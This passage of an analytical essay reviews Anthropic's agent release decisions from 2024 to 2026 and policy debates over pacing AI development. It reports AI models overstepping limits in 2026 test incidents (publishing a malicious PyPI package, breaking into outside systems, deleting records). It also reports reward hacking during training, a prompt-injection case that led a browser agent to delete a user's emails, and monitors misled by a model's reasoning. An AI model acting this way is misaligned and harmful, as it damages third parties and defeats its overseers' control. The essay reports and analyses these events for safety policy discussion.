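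The release more plausibly affected when OpenAI and Google launched their own products. Once Anthropic had a public product, each further month of testing meant losing more attention and customers. If OpenAI's caution about prompt injection was delaying its launch, Anthropic's beta gave it a stronger reason to stop waiting. Amodei had wanted to avoid creating this kind of pressure in 2022.

However, the dates alone can't show that Anthropic's release accelerated its competitors. OpenAI might have planned for January all along. Google announced Mariner alongside a new generation of its Gemini models, which gave it a reason to choose December that was unrelated to Anthropic. An outsider would need to know what launch dates each company had in mind before 22 October and whether it later decided to change them, and neither company has published this. The harm from acceleration (A in the earlier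 worked example) is therefore unknown, and a defender of the release can't assume it was zero.

The beta may also have influenced people who were not already building agents. Investors could see that a leading model could operate ordinary software, and startups could build on the feature the day it was released. This could have increased spending on agents without changing any large company's launch date. Such an effect is harder to trace than the gap between two launches, but it may matter more.

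### The commercial motive and the case for setting norms

Anthropic needed money to stay at the frontier. Amodei told TIME that Claude 3 had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train, and predicted that frontier models would cost about $1 billion in 2024. The next generation might cost $10 billion. Perrigo noted that Anthropic could pay for this by selling Claude more aggressively, which would expose the company further to the market pressures it had warned about. A distinctive new feature that businesses would pay for would clearly help sales.

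Anthropic's leaders didn't see a conflict. Jack Clark, a co-founder and then its policy chief, described the company's bet as showing "in business that a safer technology makes more money". On this view, a careful company has to be near the front to influence the others, because competitors copy successful products, not the habits of companies that have fallen behind. By the same reasoning, if someone was going to introduce agents that control a screen, it was better for the company introducing them to publish warnings, invite government testers and build monitoring from the start.

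The best evidence for this kind of influence comes from the RSP. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei said that other companies had followed within a few months of Anthropic's policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish similar policies, but all of these policies were voluntary. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, told TIME that the process could "easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive" and that governments needed to set the thresholds. The example also shows that Anthropic could influence competitors by publishing a safety policy, which it could have done for computer use without being first to sell it.

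Google and OpenAI's safeguards for their agents give a rough test of whether the beta set a standard. Google's Mariner could type, scroll and click only in the user's open browser tab, and it asked for confirmation before steps such as a purchase. OpenAI's Operator ran in a browser on the company's own computers. It handed control back to the user for passwords and payment details, asked for approval before significant actions, and refused some sensitive tasks, such as bank transfers. On email sites, it required the user to watch.

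Anthropic recommended isolation and human approval in October 2024 but left developers to supply both. Google and OpenAI built human approval into their products, and OpenAI also supplied an isolated browser. Nothing here suggests that releasing later led either company to drop basic precautions, and little suggests that they took those precautions from Anthropic. Asking before spending someone's money is an obvious step, and companies selling to consumers can't expect each customer to set up a virtual machine.

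OpenAI employees had reportedly criticized Anthropic's approach as too relaxed, so they may have seen the beta as an example to avoid. Google was more cautious about access, starting with selected testers, while Anthropic had opened its beta to every developer. When Anthropic brought a browser agent to Chrome in 2025, it also began with a limited preview.

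## How Anthropic applied the argument to later releases

Applied to later releases, Anthropic's 2024 argument implies that the company should introduce an ability while little can go wrong, then require stronger safeguards or narrower access as the stakes rise. Anthropic did not state this rule in those words, but its later decisions show how closely it followed a similar one.

| Release | Capability | Who got access | Main safeguards | Anthropic's reason |
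|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, October 2024 | 14.9% on OSWorld; ASL-2 | Any developer | Classifiers, plus advice that developers could ignore | Better to start while models need only ASL-2 safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Possibly above the weapons threshold for ASL-3 | Anthropic's customers | Filters for weapons requests, tighter security | Precaution, and practice before the safeguards became necessary |
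| Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | Claude 4 Sonnet had scored 43.9% on OSWorld | 1,000 subscribers at first | Site permissions, confirmations, blocked types of website | Learn from trusted users before a wider release |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 85.4% on OSWorld after a correction | A small group of large technology companies | Restricted access | Give those companies time to strengthen their defenses |
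| Desktop control in Cowork, 2026 | Around the human score on OSWorld | Users of Anthropic's desktop application | Permission prompts, blocked applications | Let Claude work in programs it has no other way to reach |

### The move to ASL-3

In May 2025, seven months after the computer use beta opened, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to launch with ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic had defended the beta by pointing out that its models still needed only ASL-2 safeguards, so the period it considered suitable for early experiments was short.

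Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need the higher level. But the RSP also required stronger safeguards when the company had not determined that a model was far enough below a threshold, and allowed it to apply them as a precaution. Anthropic said that acting early let it develop and test the protections before it needed them. The same reasoning was behind the computer use beta.

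To limit misuse, Anthropic added classifiers that check what users send and what the model writes, and that block a narrow range of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks that would reliably extract long sequences of such information. To prevent theft, it introduced more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Because the weights are so large, a slow connection gives the company time to notice a theft. For example, copying a one-terabyte model at 10 megabytes a second would take more than a day.

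These measures fit the rule well for weapons, but they gave computer use little direct protection. Anthropic wrote that they were not meant to address problems unrelated to those weapons, so they do not cover spam, fraud or prompt injection. They do help with the danger Anthropic described in 2024, that a model with dangerous knowledge might use a computer to apply it, because a filter that blocks the knowledge leaves the model less to apply. Anthropic kept computer use available as its models moved to the higher level.

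### The Chrome pilot

Anthropic released its browser extension, Claude for Chrome, much more carefully. On 26 August 2025 it offered the extension to 1,000 subscribers to its premium Max plan and asked for testers whose computers held nothing safety-critical or otherwise sensitive.

Anthropic wrote in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* that internal testing could not reproduce the requests people make, the sites they visit or the malicious content they encounter. The company had left this premise mostly unstated in 2024, and now drew a more cautious conclusion from it by seeking real use within a small, trusted group.

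Users of the extension chose which websites Claude could visit, and Claude asked them before publishing anything, making a purchase or sharing personal data. Anthropic blocked Claude from websites with financial services, adult content or pirated material. It also described an attack that had worked before it added new defenses. The attacker emailed a request to delete messages for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted the user's emails without checking.

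In Anthropic's tests, the extension with its new safeguards was harder to hijack than the computer use tool already available to any developer, so vulnerability to attack can't explain the extension's narrower release. A better explanation is that the extension's users were consumers in their own browsers, often logged in to their accounts, whereas Anthropic expected developers to build an isolated environment. The company may also have become more cautious since 2024.

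Access then widened quickly. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* record that the extension had 10,000 users after three weeks and opened to everyone left on the Max waiting list by the end of September, to all Max subscribers in November and to all paying subscribers on 18 December. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model supports this kind of gradual expansion, under a limit that changes as evidence arrives. Anthropic said it wanted attack success rates "much closer to zero" before a wide release but gave no figure, so outsiders could not check whether the evidence justified each step.

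Claude's independence grew along with the number of users. In September it could continue a long task while the user worked in another tab. By late November it could run tasks on a schedule and carry out an approved plan from start to finish without asking again. Changing both at once makes a pilot less informative, because a new problem could come from either the new users or the new features.

In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, a blog post about the launch, Willison (2025) credited Anthropic with devoting most of its announcement to the security risks. Two days earlier, he had written that he expected the whole idea of a browser extension containing an agent to be "fatally flawed". If he is right, a small pilot reduces the number of victims but can't lead to a safe product. Later test results are more encouraging than he expected, but no developer has shown that it can stop every attack.

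### Desktop control for ordinary users

In 2026, Anthropic let ordinary users give Claude control of their desktops through Cowork. Claude asks for permission before it uses an application, and some applications are off limits.

Cowork follows Anthropic's 2024 advice by building in the human approval that developers once had to add themselves. But it runs on a personal desktop rather than the isolated machine Anthropic had recommended. Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests, so these prompts are a weak substitute for isolation.

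Permission for a whole application is also quite broad. Someone who lets Claude use an email program exposes it to every message in the inbox, including any from an attacker. Blocking certain applications limits the worst outcomes, but Claude can still do harm in ordinary applications.

The 2024 tool for developers is no longer in beta on Anthropic's own API, though it still is on Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic now also offers products for people who have never programmed.

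### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

Anthropic applied the rule most clearly in April 2026, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of major technology companies so that they could strengthen their defenses first. The model was strong and the danger was specific. Anthropic had left this kind of closed trial out of its comparison in 2024.

The company also slowed down internally. In February, it had discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after seeing signs of reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer, and adding excessive caveats to game a reward for honesty.

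In early April, Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defenses, partly because well-resourced attackers would want to steal Mythos. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. It also froze changes to its training environments for roughly a month and found problems in more than 10% of those it was using.

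The RSP doesn't seem to have required the restricted release. The version from that February no longer mentioned cyber operations, which earlier versions had listed for assessment but given no threshold. Anthropic made its most cautious release decision by judgment, in an area where its main safety policy set no threshold. That is to its credit, but it also means nobody could have predicted the decision from the policy or used the policy to hold the company to it.

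By August, Anthropic let partners use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards, while ordinary customers had models such as Fable 5 with classifiers that block prohibited hacking.

### The end of the commitment to pause

The 2024 argument for releasing early also rested on Anthropic having stronger safeguards ready when its models became dangerous, and the RSP was the reason to believe it would. The original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required Anthropic to pause training temporarily "if our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures".

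Anthropic removed that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI, Anthropic still promises to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. It has moved more demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop thieves working for a state, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It will adopt those measures if other companies do, or if it has a clear lead.

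Anthropic also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its reasons for continuing to develop and release models. A separate roadmap sets nonbinding safety goals, and Anthropic will report its progress towards them.

#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic found its thresholds much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't establish that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, partly because stronger models arrive before such studies finish. A company can take precautions despite this uncertainty, but it will struggle to persuade governments and competitors to do the same.

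Anthropic also said that governments had acted slowly and that one company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. It cited a report in which RAND, an American research institute, describes the top level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". In a blunter explanation to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic mentioned "heightened competition".

Williams and Freund add incentives as a reason. If admitting that a model has crossed a threshold can force a company to stop, the company has a motive to find that the model hasn't.

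#### The objections

Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything.

Williams and Freund thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They also thought a pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else, because Anthropic would have lost so much by pausing. A report that finds the risk too high and then justifies going ahead would not, in their view, have the same effect. They worried that other companies would weaken their own policies without publishing more in return, and pointed out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They argued that if competition is the real obstacle, Anthropic should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation.

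Their view nevertheless became more favorable after a closer reading. Anthropic had not lowered any existing protection, and they preferred that it be honest about its limits rather than make a promise it would not keep. They had already thought the company was unlikely to pause.

Their doubts had a basis in the old text, which contained an escape clause. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second version, in force when Anthropic released computer use, was broader. It allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anyone who took the early-release argument as an assurance that later models would wait for safeguards was relying on a policy that already allowed exceptions.

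The revision still matters, because lessons about preventing harm are useful only if a company acts on them. In the earlier worked example, early release caused 1,100 units of harm when its lessons prevented half of the later incidents. Suppose Anthropic learned the same lessons but applied only half of them, because its competitors had skipped the same precautions. It would then prevent a quarter of the incidents, and the total harm would rise to 1,600 units. Early release would still cause less harm than waiting, but the difference would be much smaller.

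Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, which makes it even harder for outsiders to know what conditions a future model must meet.

### The 2026 test incidents

In four incidents, Claude models broke into real systems belonging to outsiders during capture-the-flag cybersecurity tests. None of the tests involved the computer use product, and the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to released models. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open.

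Anthropic considers the Mythos 5 incident the most worrying. The model decided to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. It needed an email address to register, so it tried to use payment credentials and find cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. When that failed, it found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. It then published three versions of the package, and 15 systems installed it. One of those systems leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

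Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as the fictional target. It recognized the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise, then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model decided it was working on a copy of the entire internet, broke into outsiders' accounts, and stopped when it realized its mistake. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

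#### What Anthropic concluded

Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July and described them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to their surroundings as a simulation. By September, it had decided that it had trusted the models' statements too much. It now found that their behavior showed biased reasoning (a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing) and recklessness (a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task).

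To test this, Anthropic restarted the Mythos 5 run from several points and edited the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not change its behavior much. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs without the earlier part of the run, were much more likely to recognize that the system was real.

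Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks, worked with other agents or tried to hide their actions. It thought such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. But it admitted that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and that couldn't be solved within the permitted area.

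#### Did lessons from weaker models carry over?

Anthropic had seen milder forms of both faults in earlier models. Mythos Preview, for example, had used low-level access to a computer's running programs to search for users' credentials. These cases showed the type of failure to expect but not how serious it would become.

A trait that is helpful in a weak model may become dangerous in a strong one, and watching the weak model won't show when that happens. Persistence is an example. Anthropic reported in 2024 that Claude would retry after running into an obstacle, but a model that fails at most short tasks can't do much damage by retrying. The runs in the 2026 incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and Mythos 5 treated PyPI's registration rules as one more obstacle. Anthropic wrote that cybersecurity tests in particular reward persistence and creativity in getting around barriers.

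In Tian and colleagues' tests, monitors caught most harmful tasks because they could read the agent's reasoning. But when Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitors missed the incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real. Other safeguards would have been more effective: Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three main incidents, and the classifiers in auto mode would have blocked two.

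Anthropic still advised isolating agents, but it had not made sure that people followed this advice. In August 2026, it admitted that it had relied largely on "a single layer of defense" in these tests, the setup of the environment. It now asks partners to verify the isolation before every test and to monitor each run in real time. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions, such as telling a model not to use the internet, because a claim that there is no internet may be false.

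The early-release argument also assumes that a company notices its problems. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic had begun searching transcripts in July only because OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment. The first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed the January case. A later search of about 481 million found nothing else as severe.

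When Anthropic recreated the conditions, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic was unsure how far these results apply outside a simulation. The results suggest that Anthropic can reduce this tendency through training once it knows what to look for, though 30% is still a high rate for such a severe action.

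### When Anthropic says it would wait now

After the incidents, Anthropic distinguished between slowing down within one company and slowing the whole field, which needs governments and competitors to take part. In November, Amodei (2026) set out his view of both in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might get ahead and the world would lose the benefits. But he wants developers to slow down enough to get safely through what he calls a treacherous stretch.

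He also acknowledged a drawback that Anthropic had left out of its 2024 argument. He wrote that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices more strongly, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wants the time to protect the weights better and to improve the models' alignment, meaning how well their behavior matches what their developers intend. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Anthropic has separately paused general releases until it improves its classifiers for detecting misuse. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address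 security*, describes the six weeks as a postponed release, although they apply to pretraining.

Anthropic paused releases of its newer models because it found a safeguard too weak for them. This follows the rule implied in 2024 more closely than anything else the company has done. It also limited employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 staff, including several senior people from capabilities work, are moving to alignment, security and safeguards.

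Anthropic will also wait two weeks before it lets a newly trained model that advances the frontier help with research on more capable successors. Amodei called this an experiment and a small first step. Constantin notes that the commitment came weeks after Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. In 2024, a model that crossed that threshold would have needed stronger safeguards before Anthropic could go ahead. Williams and Freund write that version 3.0 of the RSP only requires Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap.

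In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers two weeks hopelessly short. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the right response is to stop the car. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that the most dangerous phase would last six generations of Claude, so waits of 14 days would total 84 days. The actual delay would be shorter, since researchers can keep using the previous model during each wait.

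Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the strategy behind the proposal. He argues that Anthropic races towards superintelligence so that it can lead a race towards better safety practices, and that this encourages its competitors to join both races. He considers even Anthropic's safety practices badly inadequate, so he doesn't think they justify encouraging a race to superintelligence. But he agrees with Amodei that states should remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress and that companies should stay liable for the harm they cause.

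Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside AI companies. He also wants a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a way to slow frontier AI development as a whole. To slow development, he would rather block the training or release of models without adequate safeguards than ration the computing power used for research, because the first approach would let a company move faster by making its models safer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had objected in September to letting the industry police itself, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Legislation would partly address Karpf's objection by giving the decision to someone outside the industry.

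Until Congress acts, Anthropic decides for itself when to wait. It has said that its next models depend on whether it is satisfied with its safety and security progress by January. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible to build.
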